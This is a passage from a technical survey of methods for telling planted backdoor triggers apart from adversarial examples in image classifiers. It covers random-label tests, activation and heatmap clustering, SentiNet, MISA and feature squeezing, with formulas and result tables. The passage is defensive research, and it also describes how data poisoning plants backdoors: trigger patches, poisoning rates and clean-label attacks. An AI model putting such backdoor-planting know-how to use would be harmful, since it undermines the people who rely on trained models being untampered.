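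Choosing among ready-made triggers can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher draws the label "ship" and then tries ten patches, each of which pushes clean models towards a random one of ten classes. The chance that at least one patch pushes towards "ship" is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the researcher reports only the patch that worked, readers will think the match had a one-in-ten chance of happening.

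### What success leaves open

A trigger that passes the test can still produce adversarial examples by effect, because the way the researcher chose the label has no bearing on how much the trigger alters an image. Passing is also evidence about the models the researcher trained, and not directly about a suspect model that somebody else delivered. For example, Brown and colleagues made a sticker that causes an untampered classifier to label images "toaster". If a researcher put that sticker on training photographs and labelled them "ship", the new model would very probably learn to label images with the sticker "ship". The sticker would pass the random-label test, although it would still be an adversarial patch against the original classifier. The test can show that training can create a response to a pattern, but we still need to compare a particular model with a clean one to find out whether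 tampering created the response in it.

### Why a learnable trigger may fail

A low success rate may only mean the trigger was too faint or the model saw too few examples of it. In their 2019 clean-label attack, Turner and colleagues made the corner pattern less visible by slightly brightening or darkening the pixels underneath. With "dog" as the target, the fainter pattern failed when they poisoned 75 images but worked when they poisoned 300 or more.

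Developers often flip and crop training images at random to add variety, which can also interfere with a backdoor. When Turner and colleagues did this with "frog" as the target, the one-corner pattern became essentially ineffective, probably because the flips moved it and the crops sometimes cut it off. When they put the pattern in all four corners instead, the flips and crops increased the success rate.

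Another of Huang and colleagues' 2024 experiments shows the effect of too little data. They poisoned 1 per cent of each training set and tried to tie triggers to every label at once. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent for four kinds of trigger. The warps bend the image slightly, a neural network generates the Marksman triggers, and the positive triggers are the targeted perturbations described above.

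| Data set | Classes | Patches | Warps | Marksman | Positive triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 99.32 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 93.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.71 | 5.62 | 0.89 | 98.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 23.6 | 0.60 | 10.82 | 85.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 22.23 |

The patches worked almost perfectly with ten classes but no better than guessing with 200. Models can learn to respond to patches, but with 200 labels, each label gets only a two-hundredth of the poisoned images. The Marksman triggers failed on CIFAR-10 when ten labels shared the poisoned data, but succeeded 32.77 per cent of the time in the experiment with one randomly drawn label. That task was also easier because the model did not have to tell triggers for different labels apart. More poisoned data also helped the positive triggers, whose success rate on Tiny ImageNet rose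 by 51.29 percentage points when Huang and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the data.

Ranking the triggers in the table by success rate would also be misleading. Positive triggers did best on the two data sets with the most classes, but they need the least learning because they already work on many clean models. A model's existing response to a trigger can also work against the attacker. Huang and colleagues tried perturbations that pushed images away from one randomly drawn target label, and after poisoning these succeeded only 0.01 per cent of the time.

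### A different random label for each image

The random-label test is easy to confuse with a better-known experiment, in which each training image gets its own random label. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used it to study how much neural networks can memorise. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so the images contained no information about the labels. A small version of the Inception network still learned all the training labels. It classified 9.78 per cent of new images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes, compared with 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels. Another Inception network reproduced 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet.

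These networks had memorised individual images without learning a rule that applied to new ones. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still calls the detailed mechanism behind such poor performance on new images an open question.

In the random-label test, the researcher picks one label at random and gives it to every stamped photograph. The test would not work if the researcher mistakenly drew a separate label for each photograph. Suppose 500 photographs stamped with the corner patch were labelled this way. The patch would appear equally often with every label, so it could not help the model predict any of them. The model might memorise all 500 photographs by their other details and still show no consistent response to the patch on new ones. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model could not learn the trigger, when the training data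 had never linked the trigger to a label.

High accuracy on the stamped training photographs is no evidence that the model has learned the trigger, because a large network can simply memorise each photograph's label. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. Two models that have both learned that the patch means "ship" should also agree on new stamped photographs.

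Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used memorisation to watermark a model so that its owner can recognise copies. They took 100 abstract pictures, assigned each a random class, and trained the model on them along with the ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked model gave the assigned label for all 100 pictures. A model without the watermark did so for seven, close to the ten expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the unmarked model matched only one. The watermark had almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary data.

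Adi and colleagues call this a backdoor because they define a backdoor as any set of inputs that a model is trained to give chosen wrong labels, whether or not the inputs share a pattern. Their 100 pictures contain no trigger that someone could apply to a new photograph, so the result shows only that the model learned these particular pictures. That is enough to prove ownership, because the chance of guessing all 100 labels among ten classes is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

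### Adversarial examples with random labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also trained models on altered images with randomly drawn labels, but to learn what adversarial perturbations contain. For each training image, they drew a target class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and relabeled the image as that class. A photograph of a dog relabeled "cat" still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

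The new classifier correctly classified 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent after normal training. The classifier learned to recognise real cats and ships even though nearly every training label looked wrong to a person.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this by features that help to predict a class but that a tiny alteration can reverse. They define a feature *f* as a function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

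E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ *ρ*

for some *ρ* above zero, where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still helps after the worst permitted alteration *δ*:

E[ min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*

for some *γ* above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if no *γ* of zero or more satisfies the second inequality. On this account, the perturbation puts non-robust features of cats into the photograph of a dog. These features also occur in real photographs of cats, so a classifier that has learned them from perturbed images can use them on ordinary ones.

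Here, choosing labels at random removes the connection between the visible content and the label, so that only the perturbation can reliably predict the label. The separation is imperfect because a perturbation can also slightly change the visible features. In a published reply, Gabriel Goh found that these changes alone give the classifier a small amount of accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues addressed this objection with a second version of the experiment, in which they gave each class a fixed wrong target. All dogs might be labelled "cat", for example. The visible features of dogs then predicted "cat" during training, so a classifier that relied on them would get ordinary test images wrong. Accuracy on those images was still 43.7 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent for the reduced ImageNet.

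An arbitrary corner patch should give a very different result in this kind of experiment. Suppose someone used ten patches, one for each label, and trained a model only on photographs with randomly drawn labels and the matching patches. The model could learn which label each patch stood for, but it would learn nothing about real birds or ships. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs should therefore be about 10 per cent, but its attack success rate on new photographs with patches could be close to 100 per cent. We can use accuracy on ordinary photographs to test whether the alterations contain features of the natural classes, and the attack success rate to test whether the model responds to the trigger.

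Low accuracy on ordinary images would not prove that the alterations were backdoor triggers. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and a model trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have more than one cause.

Huang and colleagues see a sign of the same effect in their 2024 results, but their figures give it little support. They report that models poisoned with positive triggers were more accurate on ordinary images than models poisoned with the other kinds, and suggest that positive triggers contain features that help with classification. The models with positive triggers were more accurate on three of the four data sets, by at most 0.41 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the model poisoned with warped images was slightly more accurate.

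### A sound version of the test

The researcher should first fix the trigger, its position and strength, the share of data to poison, and the success rate that will count as a pass. Putting these choices on public record helps. Adi and colleagues recommend something similar for watermarks: before anyone checks a model, the owner publishes a locked version of the secret pictures and labels, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board. Otherwise a false claimant could look at the finished model and make up pictures to fit it.

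The number of draws should depend on the number of classes. With ten classes, three draws give odds of one in a thousand, but a spam filter, with only two classes, would need ten draws. Each draw needs a new model trained from new random starting values. Using several draws also guards against picking an unusual label, since Turner and colleagues found with their clean-label attack that some classes are easier to attack than others.

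The researcher also needs clean models of the same architecture, trained on the same images without triggers and with correct labels. If the patch makes a clean model answer "frog" 40 per cent of the time and a poisoned model 98 per cent, poisoning has strengthened an existing response. If the patch rarely makes a clean model answer "ship" but usually makes a poisoned model do so, poisoning has created nearly all of that response.

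To learn why a trigger failed, the researcher can train another model with a trigger known to work, such as Wang and Zhao's white square. If the square fails too, there was probably too little poisoned data or something in the training removed the trigger. If only the new trigger fails, the problem is probably the trigger itself, and the researcher can repeat the test with a stronger version and new draws.

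## Clustering activations and reading heatmaps

The two tests described so far use only models' answers, and both need at least one model besides the suspect one. An investigator who can see inside the suspect model can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These numbers may differ between a photograph of a bird and a photograph of a dog with the corner patch, even if the model labels both "bird".

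A neural network's activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Activation clustering groups inputs by their activations in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* to find poisoned examples in an unchecked training set. They reasoned that a network labels a real bird "bird" because of bird features, but gives a dog stamped with the trigger patch the same label because of dog features together with the patch, so their activations should differ.

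### Splitting each label in two

The defender first trains a model on the unchecked data, then runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender groups the images by the label the model assigns, so the "bird" group will contain both real birds and stamped dogs. Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so the defender reduces each image's activations to a few numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which describes the data through a small set of statistically independent components. They kept ten components and found that six or fourteen worked about as well.

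The k-means algorithm then divides each pile into two groups. It starts with two centres, assigns every image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns two groups even if every image in the pile is a real bird, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

One clue is the size of the groups. If 15 per cent of the pile is poisoned and the method works, the smaller group should hold about 15 per cent of the images, whereas a clean pile should divide more evenly. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well the two groups fit the data. For an image *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance from the other images in its own group, and *b*(*i*) its average distance from the images in the other group. Then

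*s*(*i*) = ( *b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*) ) / max( *a*(*i*), *b*(*i*) )

An image's silhouette value is close to 1 if the image is deep inside its own group, about 0 if it is on the border, and negative if it is closer to the other group. The silhouette score is the average of these values over all images.

Suppose each image has only one activation. Three real birds have the values 1, 2 and 3, and two stamped dogs have the values 9 and 10. If k-means puts the birds in one group and the dogs in the other, the calculation is as follows.

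| Activation | *a* | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |

The average is 0.84. If all five images were real birds with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, k-means would still split them, for example into the first three and the last two, and the score would be 0.47. Scores on real activations are much lower because, with ten components, images in the same group also differ in many directions unrelated to the split.

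The formula uses only distances, so the score would still be 0.84 if the images at 9 and 10 were adversarial examples instead of triggered inputs.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on three data sets. In MNIST, they changed some pixels in the corner of digit images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up. In American traffic signs, they added a picture of a sticky note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. In film reviews, they added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

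With 10 per cent of the MNIST data poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97 per cent of the images into poisoned and legitimate. Clustering the raw pixels the same way was only 58.61 per cent accurate, so the activations contained information about the poisoning that was hard to find in the images. Raw-pixel clustering reached 90.8 per cent when a third of each class was poisoned. Activation clustering made no mistakes on the traffic signs or the film reviews.

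If a class naturally contains several kinds of image, k-means could separate those kinds instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. To test this, the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with stamped 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still sorted 99.9 per cent of the images correctly. They suggest that the network did not need to tell 7s, 8s and 9s apart because they shared a label, but still had to distinguish them from ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s.

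These figures measure how well the two groups matched the true split between poisoned and clean data, which a defender would not know. The next table shows what a defender would see, with one column for the poisoned version of each class and one for the clean version.

| Class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Smaller group, poisoned | Smaller group, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 47% |
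| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15% | 42% |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% | 43% |
| Digit 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 44% |
| Digit 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 15% | 30% |
| Digit 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 15% | 37% |
| Digits 7 to 9, merged | 0.15 | 0.11 | 15% | 30% |
| Speed limits | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% | 37% |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 29% | 45% |
| Negative reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 | 9% | 44% |

Chen and colleagues recommend a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.15 would catch seven of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, while 0.10 would catch nine but also flag three clean classes. The poisoned warning signs scored no higher than the clean ones, and their smaller group made up 29 per cent of the class, almost the same share as in two of the clean classes.

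A third check worked better than either of these. The defender removes one group from the training data, trains a new model on the rest, and uses it to classify the removed images. If the new model mostly gives them their original labels, the group is probably legitimate. If it mostly assigns them to another class, they were probably mislabelled. The score is the number of images that keep their label divided by the number that go to the most common other class, and a group that scores below 1 counts as poisoned. In the 2018 experiments, scores were at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

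Like the clean-model test, this check uses a second model, but its result is narrower. A low score shows only that a model trained without the removed images assigns them to a class other than their label. Dogs with a faint adversarial perturbation and the label "bird" would also score low if the perturbation did not transfer to the new model. Clean-label poisoning could cause the opposite error, because the new model might classify a stamped bird as a bird, and the poisoned group would then pass the check.

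### Adversarial examples in the same plot

None of the 2018 experiments included adversarial examples. An attacker normally makes these after training, so they would not be in the data that the defender clusters. The separate group shows that stamped dogs differ from real birds. Testing whether stamped dogs also differ from adversarially perturbed dogs requires running all three through the same model.

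In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared triggered and adversarial images in a backdoored model and found that their features were similar. They added small perturbations to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to cause misclassification, without aiming for a particular label. A clean model spread the perturbed images almost evenly over the classes. A backdoored model gave most of them the backdoor's target label, and this held when the researchers repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target.

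*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which the 2024 paper extends, plots the output of the last convolutional layer for ordinary, adversarial and triggered images as points on a plane. Most of the adversarial images lie together with the triggered images and with ordinary images of the target class. The 2022 paper also measures the distances directly and finds that adversarial images made for the tampered model are significantly closer to the triggered images than those made for a clean model are.

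The overlap's practical use is better evidence for it than the plot. Niu and colleagues retrain a tampered model on its own adversarial examples with the correct labels, and report that this erases the backdoor. They say this works because the two kinds of image have similar features, so the retraining has much the same effect as training on triggered images with their true labels.

Activations might still separate the two in other cases. The perturbations were free to produce any wrong label, and a search aimed at some other class would presumably have given points elsewhere in the plot. The backdoor may also have caused the overlap, since adversarial examples for the clean model did not gather in one place. An adversarial search on a tampered model may find the response that the attacker planted, as in the later experiments by Abad and colleagues. But an investigator with a suspicious image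 has only the suspect model's activations, and if that model has been tampered with, both kinds of image may fall in the same region.

*CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes a method that searches for inputs that change a model's answer, in order to reveal backdoors. When activations from a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits were plotted, the points for these generated inputs overlapped those for the attacker's own triggered inputs.

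All these plots use t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two while trying to keep near neighbours together. It can exaggerate the gaps between groups. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) used it on the text encoder of an image generator, the part that turns a written prompt into numbers. After the researchers planted 32 backdoors in the encoder, prompts with triggers formed neat clusters around the prompts they were meant to imitate. The researchers warn that the picture "might be misleading", because t-SNE draws any dense region as a separate cluster. A gap in such a plot should be checked against distances in the original activations.

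Plotting the same triggered inputs in two models is more useful for finding the cause. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) did this with an image model that learns from unlabelled photographs, using a backdoor that tied a patch to the Rottweiler category. It plotted 500 ordinary photographs from ten categories and 50 photographs with the patch. The patched photographs lay close to the Rottweilers in the backdoored model but were spread almost uniformly in a clean model. The comparison supports the conclusion that the tampering moved the patched photographs, and neither plot would have been enough alone.

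### When a trigger leaves no cluster

Activation clustering can also fail in the other direction. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to natural backdoors, found by searching ordinary downloaded models for patterns that work like triggers. The paper used classifiers trained on ImageNet and two broad types of trigger. One changes a limited number of pixels, as a patch does, and the other changes the picture's overall style, as a photo filter does.

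For each label, they computed the silhouette score of a set of clean images and of a set that also contained triggered ones. The method needs the mixed sets to score higher, but the two kinds of set overlapped at the low end of the scale, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. A defender using the score would often have flagged the clean images and missed the triggered ones. The result was the same for triggers that work on images of every class and for those that work on only one.

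Tao and colleagues explain the failure by saying that natural triggers exploit features the model learned normally, so the method does not separate the triggered images from ordinary members of the target class. Planted triggers formed a separate group in 2018 and natural ones did not in 2022, but the two experiments differ too much to establish that clustering can tell the two kinds apart. Chen and colleagues clustered training images, mostly of digits and with a simple stamp, while Tao and colleagues used validation images from a much more varied collection. The high scores of the clean sets also show that ImageNet classes can divide into groups without any trigger. The missing control is a planted trigger in the same ImageNet models, with the same images and the same number of triggered inputs.

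Chen and colleagues' explanation of their own result also fits the 2022 result poorly. If triggered images stand out because they keep the features of their original class, a cat with a natural trigger should stand out too. Natural triggers may overwhelm the cat's features, or the variety within each class may hide them, but the silhouette scores cannot show which.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, gives further reason not to generalise from the early results. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent of the papers used the full ImageNet. The tests relied mainly on old attacks with visible triggers, and about 58 per cent of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. Most of the papers did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, the case in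 which Tao and colleagues found high silhouette scores.

The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. These included Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method that also looks for poisoned examples in the features a network has learned, but they did not retest activation clustering. Spectral Signatures often preserved the model's accuracy but left the attack success rate high. According to the review, some backdoors leave little trace in a model's features, so the absence of a separate cluster does not show that a model is clean.

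### How a heatmap is made

Activation clustering compares whole images. A heatmap shows which parts of a single image contributed to the model's answer, usually with the most influential parts in the brightest colours. For an image of a dog with the corner patch, the heatmap would ideally be bright at the corner and dim over the dog.

Grad-CAM, one of the common methods, uses the feature maps in one of the last layers of an image network. A feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly a certain visual feature is present in each part of the image. Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*th map, *Z* the number of cells in it, and *y*ᶜ the model's score for class *c* before it becomes a probability. Grad-CAM first computes how much the score would change with each cell of the map and takes the average:

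*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*ᶜ / ∂*A*ᵏ(*i*, *j*)

It then adds up the maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero:

*L* = max( 0, Σ *α*ₖ *A*ᵏ )

Suppose one map responds to the corner patch, and a stronger response raises the score for "bird", so the map gets a positive weight. Another map responds to fur, and a stronger response lowers the score, so that map gets a negative weight. The heatmap for "bird" is then bright in the corner and dark over the dog. It is also blurred, because the maps have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

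Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the answer to the pixels. It treats the model's score for a class as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and distributes it over the units of each earlier layer in turn, without changing the total:

*f*(*x*) = … = Σ *R*⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ *R*⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ *R*⁽¹⁾

Here *f*(*x*) is the score, and each sum runs over all the units of one layer, down to the pixels in layer 1. Under the simplest rule, a unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 and two inputs that contributed 1 and 2 would pass back 2 and 4. Different types of layer need different rules, so someone has to rewrite the procedure for each kind of network.

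### Clustering the heatmaps

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) combined clustering with heatmaps in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*. They used relevance propagation to draw a heatmap of every image in the suspicious class, then divided the heatmaps into two groups with k-means. The method assumes that the defender already knows which class to examine.

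An ordinary comparison, pixel by pixel, would treat two heatmaps as very different if the same sticker appeared in different places. The researchers therefore used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the internal layout of two heatmaps and ignores their position. They kept the pixels that accounted for 99 per cent of the relevance in each heatmap. For each pair of those pixels, *C* records how far apart they are. The distance then comes from the best possible matching *T* between the two heatmaps:

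GW² = min over *T* of Σ | *C*₁(*i*, *k*) − *C*₂(*j*, *l*) |² · *T*(*i*, *j*) · *T*(*k*, *l*)

*T*(*i*, *j*) is the amount of relevance at pixel *i* of the first heatmap that is matched with pixel *j* of the second, and the matching must use up all the relevance in both. The distance is small if pixels that are close together in one heatmap are matched with pixels that are close together in the other. If all the relevance lay on a sticker, moving or rotating the sticker would not change the distance.

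Schulth and colleagues put a three-by-three-pixel yellow-green sticker on pictures of German 50 km/h signs, at random positions near the centre, and labelled the pictures as 80 km/h signs. When a third of the 80 km/h class was poisoned, clustering the raw images sorted about 65 per cent of them correctly and found only about half of the poisoned ones. The table compares the other two methods at different levels of poisoning. "Found" is the share of poisoned images that the method placed in the poisoned group. The attack success rate was 100 per cent in every row.

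| Share of class poisoned | Activations: correct | Activations: found | Heatmaps: correct | Heatmaps: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 94.76% | 90.77% | 99.96% | 99.88% |
| 15% | 76.51% | 99.31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87.62% | 96.17% | 99.29% | 92.90% |
| 5% | 57.92% | 20.69% | 99.48% | 90.80% |
| 2% | 52.91% | 0% | 52.85% | 0% |

Heatmap clustering was clearly better down to 5 per cent. In ten further runs with different sticker positions and poisoned images, its accuracy averaged above 99.8 per cent and varied much less than that of activation clustering, which averaged 85 to 90 per cent. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to activation clustering, because Schulth and colleagues reduced the activations by principal component analysis, whereas Chen and colleagues had found independent component analysis more effective.

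Both methods failed at 2 per cent, although the backdoor still worked every time. An accuracy of about 53 per cent suggests that k-means split the legitimate images roughly in half and put all the poisoned ones in the half that counted as clean. K-means seems to have made a similar split in a clean-label version of the attack, but with the poisoned images in the other half. Both methods therefore flagged all the poisoned images at 2 per cent, but sorted only about 55 per cent of all images correctly. When there are few triggered inputs, k-means may not give them a cluster of their own, even if their activations or heatmaps are distinctive.

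The clean-label experiments followed the method of Turner and colleagues, so the poisoned images had both an adversarial perturbation and a sticker. With 5 per cent of the class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.09 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 57.92 per cent in the standard attack. The perturbation may have helped to set the poisoned images apart, but the paper does not pursue this possibility.

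A second result from 2022 is compatible with this. The researchers made the sticker fainter in steps while a third of the class was poisoned. At the faintest setting, the backdoor worked on only 25.65 per cent of images, but activation clustering still found 74.26 per cent of the poisoned ones. Heatmap clustering found 58.46 per cent. It also found fewer than activation clustering at the middle setting, despite the paper's claim that it consistently performs better. The experiments did not include perturbed images without stickers. If those also formed a separate group, such a group would be as much evidence of adversarial perturbation as of a backdoor.

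### Bright spots and adversarial patches

A bright corner in a heatmap shows that the corner strongly influenced the answer, but not whether a backdoor caused that influence. Brown and colleagues' sticker makes an untampered classifier answer "toaster", so a heatmap for "toaster" should be bright at the sticker for the same reason that a heatmap for "bird" is bright at the corner patch.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this similarity in a defence designed to catch any attack that is confined to a small area and works on many images, whether or not anybody has tampered with the model. It first uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the predicted class. It also makes heatmaps for other classes that seem to be present and subtracts the parts they share with that region, so that an ordinary face, for example, does not count as part of the attack. It then pastes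 the remaining region onto clean images and counts how many change to the suspicious label.

A large region could change the label just by covering the object. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region filled with random noise. An attack region should change many labels with its original content but have little effect when filled with noise. The defender measures both effects for ordinary images and treats any input well outside their usual range as an attack.

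In 2018, Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on backdoors from poisoned data, triggers from directly modified networks, and adversarial patches on clean networks. On average, it detected 96.22 per cent of the attacks and correctly passed 95.36 per cent of the ordinary inputs. It is a good defence against patches, but it can't tell where they came from because it flags all three in the same way. Pasting the suspect region onto other images shows only that the region works across images, which adversarial patches are also designed to do.

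SentiNet also misses attacks that are not confined to one area. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes each pixel's attribution, meaning how much it contributes to the model's answer, by comparing the image with a baseline such as a black picture. A separate classifier, trained only on the attributions of ordinary images, flags unusual patterns. MISA then cuts out the features whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the average, inserts them into 100 other images, and reports a trigger if at least half of those images change to the same label.

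MISA can apply the same procedure to the activations of the network's inner layers. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that it caught in 2021, using pixels alone and then using inner layers as well. The smooth triggers are faint patterns that cover the whole image and have no sharp edges.

| Trigger | Pixels only | With inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.55 | 99.37 |
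| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.27 | 94.04 |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.09 | 89.11 |
| Scattered pixels | 67.80 | 97.62 |
| Noise | 85.42 | 89.27 |
| Instagram filter | 0.34 | 93.98 |
| Smooth pattern | 0.00 | 98.84 |
| *False alarms on clean models* | *2.81* | *14.72* |

Using pixels alone, MISA found most of the planted triggers that were small patches but almost none of those that were filters or smooth patterns. Whether a pixel heatmap shows a clear spot therefore depends more on the shape of the alteration than on its origin. A small patch may produce a clear spot with or without a backdoor, and a smooth trigger may produce none even when the backdoor works almost every time.

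In the same study, Kiourti and colleagues also trained their classifier directly on the last layer's activations instead of attributions. It performed poorly. On MNIST it flagged 70 per cent of the triggered images but also 70.1 per cent of the clean ones, and on German traffic signs it flagged 75.8 per cent of the triggered images and 100 per cent of the clean ones. The classifier had seen only clean images and judged each new one separately, whereas activation clustering compares many images at once, so this is not quite a test of clustering. It does show that someone with a single suspicious image cannot count on the clear separation that Chen and colleagues found in a whole training set.

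The last row of the table comes from models without a backdoor. When MISA used the inner layers of these models, it flagged 14.72 per cent of ordinary images as containing a trigger. In each case, features taken from an unaltered image changed the labels of at least half of the other images. A test for trigger-like behaviour can therefore give a positive result when there is neither a backdoor nor an adversarial perturbation.

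To learn more about the cause, an investigator could draw the heatmap for "bird" on both the suspect model and a clean model of the same design. If the corner patch is bright only on the suspect model's heatmap, and only that model classifies the photograph as "bird", tampering is the likely explanation. The difference in classification already suggests tampering, but the heatmaps can help rule out some other part of the photograph as the reason for it.

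## Squashing inputs and measuring how the answer changes

With clustering and heatmaps, an investigator examines an input as it is. An investigator can also change the input slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. If a photograph of a dog gets the label "bird" only because of a faint perturbation, another small change may be enough to restore the label "dog".

"Squashing" can mean defending against adversarial examples by compressing the whole input, for example by allowing fewer shades of each colour. It can also mean limiting only the perturbation so that no pixel value leaves an allowed range, which comes from methods for making adversarial examples.

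### Comparing answers before and after

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed compression as a way to detect adversarial examples. They argue that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work in. A digital image usually stores each colour value in eight bits, which allows 256 levels. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following rule reduces them to *i* bits:

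*Q*(*x*) = round( (2ⁱ − 1) · *x* ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

The detector runs the model on the original image and on the squeezed one, then compares the two lists of class probabilities, *g*(*x*) and *g*(*Q*(*x*)):

score = ‖ *g*(*x*) − *g*(*Q*(*x*)) ‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. The score is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 2 if the model gives one class 100 per cent before squeezing and a different class 100 per cent afterwards. Suppose the model gives "bird" 95 per cent and "dog" 5 per cent before squeezing, and "bird" 10 per cent and "dog" 90 per cent afterwards. The score is then 0.85 + 0.85, or 1.70.

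Xu and colleagues used only legitimate images to set the alarm threshold, at a value that at most 5 per cent of them exceed. For CIFAR-10 at four bits the threshold was 0.793, so the photograph in the example would raise an alarm. For MNIST at one bit it was 0.0005, because handwritten digits lose almost no information when every pixel becomes pure black or white. Colour photographs lose a great deal, so at one bit the CIFAR-10 threshold rose to 1.9997, and the detector caught only 1.3 per cent of successful adversarial examples.

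### Rounding at four bits

With four bits, 2⁴ − 1 is 15, so the permitted levels are 17/255 apart. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, they are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. The table shows how rounding affects some individual pixels.

| Original value | Change | Altered value | Original after rounding | Altered value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | +8 | 127 | 119 | 119 |
| 119 | +9 | 128 | 119 | 136 |
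| 125 | +8 | 133 | 119 | 136 |
| 119 | +16 | 135 | 119 | 136 |
| 0 | +255 | 255 | 0 | 255 |

In the first row the pixel starts exactly on a level, and a shift of 8 is less than half a step, so rounding removes it. A shift of 9 crosses the halfway point and grows to 17. The result also depends on the rounding rule. If the software always rounded down, a pixel lowered from 119 to 111 would become 102 instead of returning to 119.

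Most pixels in a photograph start between levels, as in the third row. If their values are spread evenly between levels, a shift of 8 carries 8 pixels in every 17 across a halfway point, and rounding moves each of those by a full 17. The average change is therefore still 8. Rounding erases the perturbation from about half the pixels and roughly doubles it in the others, which may spoil an alteration that a search has tuned pixel by pixel.

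Squeezing does not change the corner patch, however, because its pixels are all black or white and the formula turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1 at every bit depth. If the backdoor depends on the patch, the model should still output "bird", and the score should stay close to zero.

Reducing the bit depth may erase a faint trigger. Turner and colleagues tried less visible versions of their corner pattern, with shifts of 16, 32 and 64 on the 255-point scale. At four bits, even the shift of 16 survives in nearly every pixel because it is almost a full step. At three bits, the levels are about 36 apart, and a shift of 16 vanishes from any pixel that starts on a level. The same backdoor trigger can therefore pass or fail the test depending on the bit depth the tester picks. Four-bit rounding can remove the positive triggers of Huang and colleagues from many pixels, because they change no pixel by more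 than 8.

### Adversarial examples that survive

Adversarial examples with large alterations can also survive squeezing. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on eleven attacks, each applied to 100 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows six of the attacks, with the average size of the alteration and the percentage of successful adversarial examples that each of two kinds of squeezing detected. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, here two pixels by two.

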